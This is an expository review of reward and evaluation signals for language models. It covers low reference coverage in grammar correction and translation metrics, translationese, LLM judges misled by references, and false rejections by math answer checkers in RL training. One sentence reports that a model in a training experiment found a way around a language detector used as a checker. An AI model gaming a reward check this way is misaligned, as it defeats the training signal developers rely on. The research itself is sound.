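Other researchers had suggested dividing every system's score by the score that a human corrector gets. This would work if all systems lost the same share of their score to low coverage. But two systems scored higher than the perfect corrector. They made mistakes and still lost fewer points, because they made only a few changes, which the references were likely to contain.

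### The incentive to leave errors alone

Choshen and Abend call this problem low-coverage bias, and they work out when it makes doing nothing the better choice. Suppose that a system finds a phrase that looks wrong. Let p_detect be the probability that the phrase really is wrong, and p_correct the probability that the system's best correction is valid. If the system changes the phrase, it earns the reward only when the correction is valid and also appears in the references, which has a probability of p_correct × coverage. If it leaves the phrase alone, it earns the reward when the phrase was right all along, which has a probability of 1 − p_detect. It therefore does better to leave the phrase alone when

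p_correct × coverage < 1 − p_detect

Suppose a phrase has an 80% chance of being wrong (p_detect = 0.8), a proposed correction has a 70% chance of being valid (p_correct = 0.7), and the references include 20% of valid corrections (coverage = 0.2). Correcting the phrase earns 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 on average, and leaving it alone earns 0.2. A reader would prefer the correction, but the original scores higher until coverage rises above 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Deducting points for unmatched edits widens the gap. If the deduction is half the reward, correcting earns 0.14 − 0.5 × 0.86 = −0.29 on average.

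Coverage also depends on the type of error. A noun that should be plural usually has one obvious fix, which almost any reference will contain. A badly chosen verb might have a dozen good replacements, and the reference has one of them. The same scoring rule therefore encourages a system to fix plurals and leave badly chosen verbs alone.

Among valid answers, the rule favors the predictable ones. If the references are M independent samples of what people write, the expected exact-match reward for a valid answer y is

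1 − (1 − P(y))^M

With one reference, the average reward for an answer y is P(y), the probability that a person would write it. A correction that 10% of people would write gets 0.1 on average, and an equally valid one that 0.1% would write gets 0.001. With 20 references, the averages are 0.88 and 0.02. The policy doesn't have access to the references when it answers, so it maximizes its average reward by producing the answer people are most likely to write.

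The systems that Choshen and Abend examined behaved much as this reasoning predicts. The references for their test essays include 36 sentences with six changed words, but no system changed six words in more than five sentences. Systems from a 2014 competition attempted 96% as many corrections of singular and plural nouns as the references contain, compared with 28% for choice of noun and 15% for choice of verb. Punctuation did not fit the pattern, because it usually offers few options but the figure was only 20%.

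Choosing a better verb is also harder than adding an "s", so part of the gap may reflect ability. Choshen and Abend accept that low coverage may not be the original cause of under-correction, but argue that such scoring would at least perpetuate it. They also point out that the usual tests of a metric would miss the problem, because a metric that rewards under-correction can still rank systems in the same order as people do if all the systems under-correct equally.

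### Billions of translations

A translator has more freedom than a grammar corrector. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to write down every correct English translation of 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. Annotators listed equivalents for each phrase and then ways of combining them. For example, "prime minister", "PM", "head of government" and "premier" can each go into "the Italian …" or "the … of Italy", which gives eight phrases. These choices multiply over a whole sentence, and the annotators' merged work gave a median of 21 billion translations per Arabic sentence and 26 billion per Chinese sentence.

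Even these networks were incomplete. Translations that other people had made independently differed from their nearest match in the network by edits equal to 19% of the length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were trivial, such as "this" for "that". Some of the billions of translations in the networks are also bad English, although 90% of the nearest matches were judged grammatical by at least one of three English speakers.

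The networks can show how much of a metric's penalty comes from missing references. Dreyer and Marcu scored human and machine translations from Arabic on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst). With a single reference, TERp, a metric that counts edits, gave the human translations 35.9 and the machine translations 46.5, which is 30% more. Counting edits to the nearest translation in the network gave 17.9 and 34.4, or 93% more. Human raters gave 5.3 and 50.4. Most of the human translations' penalty under TERp was therefore for wording, and this penalty hid much of their lead over the machine translations.

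### Translationese

Professional translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, and they sometimes simplify the message. Linguists call text with these traces translationese. Because translators share these habits, the references are not a random sample of good translations, which makes their low coverage a bigger problem for comparing systems.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested how this affects scores by comparing three English-to-German systems. The first learned only from existing sentences and their translations. The second also used back-translation, in which developers machine-translate ordinary German text into English and train the system to reproduce the original German from the English. The third used automatic post-editing, in which another model rewrites the translation to sound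 more natural. Human raters scored how well each system's translations conveyed the meaning of the English.

| | Plain system | Post-editing | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

People ranked back-translation first and the plain system last, but the plain system had the highest BLEU score against the standard reference. Linguists also rewrote that reference as much as they could without changing its meaning. BLEU scores against the rewritten version matched the human ranking, though adjacent systems differed by only 0.2 points.

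The test headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" shows the difference in style. The standard German reference keeps the two halves in that order, while one paraphrase turns the sentence around, so that the problems of Harlem's churches silence the bells. A system that translates phrase by phrase will share more word sequences with the standard reference than a system that writes freer German. For the best-rated system at WMT 2019, the four-token sequence that most often matched the standard references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. With the paraphrases, the most frequent matches were items like "Wheeling, West Virginia". Among the seven systems that people rated best, that system had the sixth-highest BLEU score with the standard reference, but the highest when Freitag and colleagues used the paraphrased one.

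Errors in the standard references are unlikely to explain why they produced the worse ranking, because raters found them slightly more accurate than the paraphrases (85.3 against 81.8). The difference probably came from their style. Adding a second standard reference helped little, since it was written in the same style.

### Learned metrics in 2025 and 2026

The systems in that experiment are now outdated, and BLEU gives no credit for synonyms. Metrics that compare meanings were already less affected in 2020, but they still ranked systems more accurately with the paraphrased reference. Learned metrics might avoid the problem altogether.

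*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports figures that nearly isolate the effect of wording. WMT's 2024 English-to-German test set has two human translations, and annotators marked the errors in both. In 73 passages, they found no errors in either. With one translation of these passages as the reference, the other scored 59.9 out of 100 on chrF but 0.961 out of 1 on xCOMET. It scored 0.963 on CometKiwi, a related metric that doesn't use a reference. Differing from the reference therefore lowered the xCOMET score by at most 0.039. The sample is small, though, and two human translations may well share the habits of translationese, so a freer translation might lose more.

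Some learned metrics rely heavily on the reference. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) tests COMET, an older metric related to xCOMET, on 6,902 examples. COMET's average score was 0.88 with matching inputs, 0.84 with a mismatched source, and 0.45 with a mismatched reference. In the last case, the translation was still correct for its source, so giving COMET the correct source did little to offset the mismatched reference. The experiment does not measure the penalty for a translation that is merely worded differently from its reference, which is a much milder mismatch.

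A wording penalty should be largest for idioms and slang, because a good translation of them can look nothing like the original. In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,530 human ratings of translations of social media posts, idioms, poems and literary prose between Chinese and English. They report that traditional metrics often give high scores to literal translations with the wrong meaning and low scores to idiomatic ones. Their results suggest that the reference is not responsible, since MetricX-24 scored 56.2 on their combined measure of agreement with people when it had a reference, while its reference-free version scored 41.7. The network presumably got the idiom's meaning from the reference.

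Gemini 3.0 Pro drafted most of the references and annotators edited only 29% of them, which weakens the comparison. These references may be closer in style to the systems' translations than a professional translator's would be. A prompted language model without a reference scored 77.2, higher than either version of MetricX, so the literalism seems to come largely from how the smaller networks learned to score.

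Researchers who worry about translationese sometimes choose a reference-free metric, as *Lost in Literalism* (2025) does, but this may not remove the bias toward it. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had judges choose, without a reference, between a human-written text and a version of it machine-translated into another language and back. GPT-4o showed little bias in languages with plenty of training data, but often preferred the machine-translated version in languages with little. The judge's preferences tracked how predictable each text was to a language model.

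Stiff, unnatural translations are similarly hard to blame on references. One system at WMT 2024 had the best automatic scores, but people judged other systems better. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, conclude that the system's developers had clearly optimized it for COMET. Annotators rated the system highly for conveying the meaning, but its fluency had suffered.

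Flamich and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between accuracy, which is a system's average score on a metric, and naturalness, which is how closely its output as a whole resembles ordinary text in the target language. For example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" makes it clear that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" loses this, and "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. The best accuracy any system can reach never rises as the minimum naturalness rises, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. They also prove, under a mild condition, that the last gains in accuracy require giving up the most naturalness.

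The proof covers metrics that compare a translation with the source as well as those that use a reference. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that references are not the main cause. It examines pairs of systems in which one conveyed the meaning better and the other was more fluent. MetricX-24 preferred the more accurate system in 64% of these pairs with a reference and in 66% without one. Human annotators' overall MQM scores favored the more accurate system in 86% of pairs. A metric that puts meaning before fluency may therefore be following the human ratings it learned from.

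Overlap metrics heavily penalize unfamiliar wording in ordinary sentences, while a good learned metric seems to penalize it only slightly. Learned metrics still have trouble with free and idiomatic translations, but recent evidence suggests that this is due more to their training than to the references.

### When only relative scores matter

Low coverage might be harmless in GRPO training if every answer in a group lost the same number of points for differing from the reference, because an equal deduction leaves the advantages unchanged.

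The reward that valid answers lose for differing from the reference cancels out within a group only if wrong answers lose just as much. Under exact matching, a group might contain three valid corrections and one bad one, none of them identical to the reference. All four score 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't learn to prefer the valid corrections to the bad one.

Low coverage also lowers the scores of some valid answers more than others, as an experiment by Choshen and Abend shows. They took the 100 best candidates that one grammar-correction system produced for each sentence and selected the one with the highest score against the references. Like GRPO, this compares only answers to the same task. The more references they used, the more words the selected corrections changed. If low coverage lowered every candidate's score by the same amount, adding references would not affect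 the choice.

The researchers argue that using more references is unlikely to have encouraged needless changes. If even one reference leaves a phrase as it is, the selected output can too, so the extra changes should mostly correct real errors. More references also led to more changes in text simplification, where one system's selected outputs left 50 sentences unchanged with one reference and 29 with eight. The researchers did not train a system this way because no large enough collection of texts with many references existed.

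The three German systems are further evidence that the deduction differs between systems. An equal deduction would have kept them in the order that people preferred, but the plain system scored 1.5 BLEU points higher than back-translation, even though people rated back-translation 3.3 points higher.

With a learned metric, the differences between valid answers are much smaller, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, which can magnify them. Suppose a group contains four good translations. Two resemble the reference and score 0.99, and two are worded differently and score 0.95. The mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as if the scores had been 1 and 0. If the group contains one translation of each kind and two wrong ones that score 0.5, the advantages are about +1.08 for the translation that resembles the reference, +0.91 for the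 other good one and −1 for each wrong one. Both good translations now have positive advantages, so the policy learns to produce both. A small penalty for wording would therefore matter little early in training, when wrong answers are common, but it would matter more once they are rare.

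## Judges and answer checkers that reject correct answers

Overlap metrics compare wording, so they penalize valid answers that are phrased differently from the reference. People and language models can compare meaning, so they should be able to accept these answers. The evidence on whether people do is divided. Language models handle unfamiliar wording better, but they can still reject a correct answer because it contains facts that the reference leaves out. Answer checkers also reject many correct answers, even though they only have to compare two short results.

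### People who rate against a reference

In *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, Fomicheva and Specia (2016) asked 20 native English speakers to rate the same 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences. Each of four groups of raters saw a different professional translation as the reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The groups' average ratings ranged from 1.98 to 2.74.

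One of these translations was "But all this is beyond the control of you." Raters gave it an average of 3.4 when their reference was "But all this is beyond your control", and 2.0 when it was "However, you cannot choose yourself." Fomicheva and Specia conclude that the reference strongly biases raters. But the second reference doesn't clearly mean the same thing as the first, so a low rating may have been the right answer to the question. The researchers also chose sentences whose machine translation resembled some references much more than others, so the effect on ordinary sentences is probably smaller.

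*Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) reanalyzed the same ratings and reached the opposite conclusion. Part of the original evidence was that two raters agreed slightly more often when they had the same reference. After Ma and colleagues corrected errors in the confidence intervals, this difference was no longer statistically significant. Within one group, where everyone had the same reference, individual raters' averages differed by as much as 0.97, more than the 0.76 gap between the highest and lowest groups. A new experiment with crowd workers also found no significant evidence of bias.

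Toral's WMT 2019 results suggest that references bias human raters, but they aren't conclusive because the type of rater also changed. Any such bias is hard to separate from ordinary disagreement between raters.

### A judge that looks for errors in summaries

Unlike translators of the same sentence, who try to convey the same content, two people who summarize an article may choose different facts, so a correct summary can include facts that the reference leaves out. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how a language model judge handles this. It used FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which people have labeled each sentence as correct or factually wrong. FRANK also has a human-written reference summary for every article. The test covered 310 summaries with 632 sentences, 320 with errors and 312 without.

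Kumar and colleagues asked the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to report the errors in each summary under four conditions that differed only in what it received besides the summary. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it doesn't flag. A judge that guesses or flags every sentence scores 0.5.

| What the judge saw with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
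|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without any other material, the judge flagged most sentences as wrong, including correct ones. Giving it the article made it much more selective. Giving it the reference instead of the article did not help, and adding the reference to the article raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. Of all the sentences it flagged, 74% were wrong when it had only the article, compared with 58% when it had both. Flagging every sentence would have given 51%.

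Kumar and colleagues think the cause is that a reference summary covers only some of the facts. In the example of the 300 job cuts, suppose the article also reports that the company closed two factories. A summary that mentions the closures is correct, but nothing in the reference supports it. A judge that has only the reference cannot distinguish this true detail from an invented one, so the coverage problem applies to content as well as wording.

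That doesn't explain why a judge makes errors when it also has the article and could look up the closures. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies mainly on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in a long one. They did not test this interpretation.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Employees of a company, Hosho, ran it with only one judge and one collection of summaries. A sentence counted as flagged if the judge reported a problem with it in any of three runs, which raises the false-positive rate in all four conditions. A small language model matched the reported problems to particular errors or sentences, and nobody checked its matches by hand. When a second model repeated a sample of this matching, it found far fewer matches, but the drop was about the same with the article (19 points) as without it (21 points). The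 comparison between conditions is therefore more reliable than the individual percentages. It was also stable across two further runs, in which the judge scored 0.555 and 0.551 with the reference alone, and 0.619 and 0.627 with both texts.

Shi and colleagues' judges, by contrast, did better with a reference, probably because the references supplied knowledge that the judges lacked. The judge in the FRANK experiment already had everything it needed in the article. Clearer instructions on how to use the reference, which helped Shi and colleagues' judges, might also have led the FRANK judge to flag fewer errors that weren't there.

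### Questions with one answer

Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test on 500 questions from HaluEval, which pairs a correct answer to each question with a plausible wrong one. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer, and 0.919 when it also saw the reference answer. Showing it a passage containing the relevant facts instead of the reference gave 0.852, and adding the reference to that passage raised accuracy by another 0.051. On FRANK, by contrast, adding the reference to the article had made the judge worse.

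Part of this gain is almost automatic, because the correct answers in the test repeat the reference. The judge only had to match them to it, and it rejected 4.4% of them. Wrong answers are a fairer test of what the reference adds. The judge rejected 88.2% of those with the reference and 85.0% with the passage.

The baseline of 0.645 is also surprisingly low. When the judge was given the question but no reference answer, it rejected 54% of the correct answers. When it was given the answer without the question, it rejected only 20%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer, which it then used as a reference. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording.

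A reference works better here than for summaries because only one answer is valid, so any answer that disagrees with a correct reference is wrong.

### Correct answers in the wrong form

Mathematics problems usually have a single correct value too, so the remaining difficulty is recognizing that value in a different form. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, fails to do this. A model with 7 billion parameters answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and the checker rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two larger language models then compared the rejected answers with the references, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this test, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

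The most common cause of wrongly rejected answers was ordinary language in the answer or the reference. Formatting, such as a missing space, came next. Notation was third, such as when an answer gives the interval (3, ∞) and the reference has the inequality x > 3.

The 38.5% figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The share of correct answers that checkers reject is usually lower in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers to mathematics problems on average. For general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65%.

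A checker's settings can matter as much as its rules. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that preserve their meaning, such as adding a period or leaving a fraction unreduced. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore an error, and nobody has to judge individual cases. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts, including some on deliberately wrong answers, and scored each checker only on the types of rewrite it claims to handle. Two of the four checkers were configurations of the same program, math-verify. One reads LaTeX, the standard code for typesetting formulas, and the other reads plain expressions.

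| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Three-step checker (exact text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% | Could not read the answer (all failures) |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

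The two versions of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. These percentages do not predict how many correct answers each checker would reject in training, because models don't write all these variants equally often. But they show that many false rejections have simple causes, such as a final period, which a program can remove before it compares two answers.

### How checker errors weaken the training signal

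Checkers also make the opposite mistake. The three-step checker in Xin's audit accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) combines both kinds of error in a single number, Youden's index:

J = 1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate

The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. J is the average reward for a correct answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that decides by tossing a coin has a J of 0.

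Suppose a policy gets 40% of its answers right, and the checker rejects 30% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Then J = 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. The table compares this checker with a perfect one.

| | Perfect checker | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, correct answers | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average reward, wrong answers | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average reward, all answers | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| Correct answers, relative to the overall average | +0.6 | +0.36 |
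| Wrong answers, relative to the overall average | −0.4 | −0.24 |

With the faulty checker, both differences in the last two rows shrink to 0.6 of their former size, which is the value of J. Correct answers still become more likely and wrong ones less likely, but more slowly. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which also changes slightly, so the final factor in a large group would be 0.62.

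J lets us compare checkers that make different kinds of errors. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is about 0.90. A language model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J is about 0.50.

According to the theory, a policy improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Gupta and Joshi report that the paper's own code-writing experiments are broadly consistent with this. But J did not completely determine the outcome. At a J of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

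The theory also assumes that a checker's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct, but real checkers tend to reject particular forms of answer. Suppose again that a policy gets 40% of its answers right, but writes half of these as fractions and half as decimals, and the checker rejects every fraction. The false rejection rate is 50% and J is 0.5, so the theory predicts that all correct answers get half the usual encouragement, +0.3 instead of +0.6. In fact, the average reward is 0.2, so decimals get +0.8 while fractions get −0.2, the same as wrong answers. The policy will learn to write decimals, and the false rejections will then disappear.

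A checker's mistakes can also depend on the question. Suppose a checker rejects 20% of correct answers and each group contains four correct answers. If it rejects them independently at random, it will reject all four in only 0.16% of groups (0.2⁴). If it instead rejects every correct answer to one question in five, 20% of groups will have no correct answer that earns a reward, and the policy will learn nothing from those groups. Real checkers probably fall between these cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's mistakes on different answers to the same question, although some of this may reflect question difficulty.

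### Slower learning or a lower limit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared rejecting correct answers at random with rejecting those in a particular format. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, which the models initially did correctly roughly 20% of the time. A program can check this task perfectly, so the researchers could add errors deliberately and still measure the models' true accuracy. In one format test, the checker rejected correct answers that contained the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula. In the other, it rejected correct answers that lacked the marker. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved on a single attempt after 500 training steps.

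| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that false rejections of both kinds delay learning but leave the final result much the same. This is clearly true of Qwen, which lost at most 1.5 points. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random and 8.9 when the model had to use the marker. These runs may have stopped before OLMo could catch up. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a larger OLMo model and only 250 steps, the gap was wider, which they attribute to the shorter training. A developer with a fixed training budget would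 still end up with a worse model if the delay were long enough.

False acceptances did more lasting damage than false rejections. When the checker accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one, Qwen finished at 69.2% and OLMo at 54.3%. Within about 50 steps, nearly every answer received the reward, so training no longer pushed the models to become more accurate. With false rejections, the policy can still improve as long as it can find a correct answer that the checker accepts.

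In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Almost no correct answers earned a reward at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo found a way around the language detector. The measure in the table doesn't penalize Qwen's switch to Chinese, because the numbers are still right, but the switch makes the answers worse for a user who wanted an explanation in English. A policy that recovers its accuracy may still have stopped using every valid way of answering that the checker rejects.

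If a checker rejects all correct answers on some subject, nothing the policy does earns a reward there. Egashira and colleagues point out that training on that subject can then at best reach a plateau, though they did not run this experiment. Rejections that affect random questions are less serious because the policy can learn the same skill from other questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Not every policy is this robust, since another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed 30%.

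Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence on real checkers. They followed Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on difficult mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct answer to about 50% of the problems, while the larger language models used as checkers found none for only 35%. In the 15% of problems where only Prime Verifier found no correct answer, the model had answered correctly at least once but learned nothing from it.

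The researchers then trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, also called TinyV, to recognize false rejections. It reexamines an answer only after the rule-based checker has rejected it, and it adds about 6% overhead to training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions that tend to cause false rejections, once with the rule-based checker alone and once with TinyV added. HardVerify-Math, the first test in the table, is their own set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check.

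| Test | Rule-based checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| MATH500 | 72.4% | 73.4% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math; the average of the other three tests rose by only 0.2 points. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 6.4 points on HardVerify-Math and an average of 1.6 on the others. False rejections therefore did most of their harm on the kinds of answer that the checker handles badly, which is consistent with their being tied to particular subjects rather than random. The comparison may understate the benefit on the other three tests, because the researchers graded those with Prime Verifier, which could have rejected some of the same correct answers again, but graded HardVerify-Math with a language model.

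Avoiding questions with hard-to-check answers did not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 questions with simple answers that rules can check easily. It scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math, 5.6 points lower than after training on the harder-to-check questions with the faulty checker. The two sets of questions may differ in other ways, but the policy seems to have learned more from the harder-to-check questions, even though the checker rejected some of its correct answers.

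## How often reference answers are wrong

The judges and checkers described so far made mistakes even though the reference was right, but references also contain errors. How many an audit finds depends on who checks the references, what they compare them with and what they count as an error. For example, one group of annotators gave a human translation from WMT's 2024 competition an average of 1 penalty point per passage, while another group gave it 9.

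### WMT's references from 2022 to 2024

Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators could still tell human translations from machine ones in WMT's 2020 data. Later results are less favorable to the human translators. WMT's annotators mark errors in the human reference just as they do in the competing systems' translations. Kim and colleagues collected these MQM annotations for 2022 to 2024. They counted all errors, from serious mistranslations to punctuation, except those in the source text and those the organizers had planted to test the annotators.

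The table gives each reference's rank, the share of its passages with at least one error, and its average penalty. Lower penalties are better, but they can only be compared within a row because the texts and annotators differ between rows.

| Year and languages | Rank of reference | Passages with an error | Penalty: reference | Penalty: best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 English–German (two references) | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30% and 36% | 0.64 and 0.91 | 0.79 |
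| 2022 English–Russian | 1 of 16 | 41% | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86% | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| 2023 English–German | 1 of 13 | 59% | 3.09 | 3.81 |
| 2023 Hebrew–English | 1 of 13 | 30% | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 12 of 16 | 87% | 4.86 | 2.10 |
| 2024 English–German (two references) | 6 and 9 of 19 | 42% and 48% | 1.96 and 2.23 | 1.69 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | 8 of 15 | 19% | 0.55 | 0.12 |
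| 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 2 of 15 | 32% | 1.38 | 1.25 |

A reference came first in five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. The choice of languages could explain part of this change. English to German is the only pair that appears every year, and its better reference ranked first in 2022 and 2023 and sixth in 2024.

The 2022 English-to-Chinese reference ranked first even though annotators marked errors in 86% of its passages, because they found even more to criticize in the machine translations. Of the references, the 2024 Spanish one had the smallest share of passages with errors, but seven systems still did better. Kim and colleagues point out that the range of these shares, from 19% to 87%, reflects differences in annotation practice as much as differences in quality. The two references with the highest shares come from the language pairs where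 annotators also marked the most errors in the machine translations. For one of those pairs, English to Chinese, three people annotated each passage instead of one, which may also have raised the share.

The 2024 ranks also have a flaw that counts against the human translators. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, report that for German and Spanish the annotators compared translations of speech with an automatic transcript. Where the transcript was wrong, an accurate translation of the speech looked wrong. The Spanish reference received 2.42 penalty points per passage on speech and at most 0.20 on news, social media and literature.

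Recalculating the ranking without speech from their published averages moves the German references up from sixth and ninth to second and about seventh, and the Spanish reference from eighth to fourth. The Spanish reference's gap to the best system shrinks from 0.43 points to about 0.07. For Japanese to Chinese, the annotators had a corrected transcript, and the reference came second. So the best system still beat the references in all three pairs, but its lead in German and Spanish was smaller than in the official scores.

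### Translators with more time

WMT's annotators work quickly. To find out what they miss, Popov, Negodin and colleagues had 13 professional translators re-evaluate part of WMT's 2024 English-to-Russian data (*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, 2026). The translators rated the human reference and the seven best systems on nearly 500 passages. They marked each error, gave it a severity from 1 to 5, and then scored the passage separately for accuracy and fluency. A second group of native Russian speakers with advanced English, not necessarily trained in translation, rated the same texts under WMT's own, simpler protocol.

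The times and error counts below are for all eight translations together, and the last two columns are for the reference alone.

| Annotators | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Reference's MQM penalty | Reference's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1 of 8 |
| Second group | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 10.01 | 4 of 8 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 9.38 | 3 of 8 |

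The second group followed the same protocol as WMT's annotators and marked five times as many errors, so the difference comes mostly from the people and the time they took. The professional translators also marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, which suggests that WMT's annotators missed errors more often than they marked false ones. Some errors are a matter of opinion, though. When three members of the second group annotated the same passages, any two of them agreed on about 59% of the errors.

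The reference scored 80.8 out of 100 for accuracy, behind Claude 3.5 (82.4) and a system from the translation company Dubformer (83.7). It scored highest for fluency, with 87.1 to Dubformer's 84.1, so the overall winner depends on how much weight fluency gets. When Popov and colleagues added up the severity of all errors, the reference, Dubformer and Claude were statistically tied.

These results come from a single reference in one language pair, and only one translator rated each passage. Five of the six researchers work at Yandex, whose system was among those rated, but it came only sixth in accuracy and third in fluency. The human translator wrote the most natural Russian, which is surprising after the evidence on translationese, but a reference can be stiffer than ordinary writing and still read better than a machine translation.

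### WMT in 2025 and 2026

The decline of 2024 did not continue in 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were statistically in the top group for 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. The human translation had the best score in both pairs that WMT rated with MQM. It won outright for Japanese to Chinese, where the reference had come second the year before, and tied with two systems for English to Korean.

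The organizers had picked texts that a model predicted would be hard to translate. This may have hurt the machines' translations more than the human ones, although Kocmi and colleagues note that good references are also harder to get for such texts. Different sponsors paid for different languages, so the references came from several translation agencies and varied widely in quality. The Icelandic reference scored 87.5 out of 100, ten points above the best system, while the Czech to German reference scored 82.8, below eight systems.

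The Maasai reference scored only 9.6, and the best system scored 9.8. Either the professional translators produced something nearly useless or the annotators applied an unusual standard. The ratings don't show which, because the annotators' scores for Maasai correlated at just 0.17, the lowest for any language.

Such ratings can be rough. For Serbian, a translation researcher found that the official annotators had overlooked words that don't exist and marked correct passages as errors. The researcher re-annotated nine translations of 40 documents, and also marked unusually idiomatic passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still clearly better than the human translation, but two other systems that had beaten the human translation in the official results were now about level with it. Only 15 translated passages had no errors, and three of those were by the human translators.

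Kocmi and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, grade the references without any other translation to compare them with. This costs far less than hiring translators, but the Icelandic reference received the second-lowest of the 13 grades, even though people had rated it far above every system. Command A, which was not optimized for Icelandic, graded that reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did.

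None of these audits measures the best that human translators can do. WMT's translators are professionals, but their work doesn't necessarily get the revision that a published book or a sworn legal translation would. WMT announced that any references for 2026 would be corrected machine translations or machine-generated pseudo-references, so errors in them may come from the machine output.

### Answer keys

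Gupta and Joshi's survey collects several audits that found substantial error rates in answer keys, even though a question, unlike a translation, usually has one correct result. Reference solutions were wrong for 11% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In a sample of tasks that require a model to turn a question into a database query, 62% had annotation errors. About 20% of the labels were wrong in PRM800K, a dataset that records whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct.

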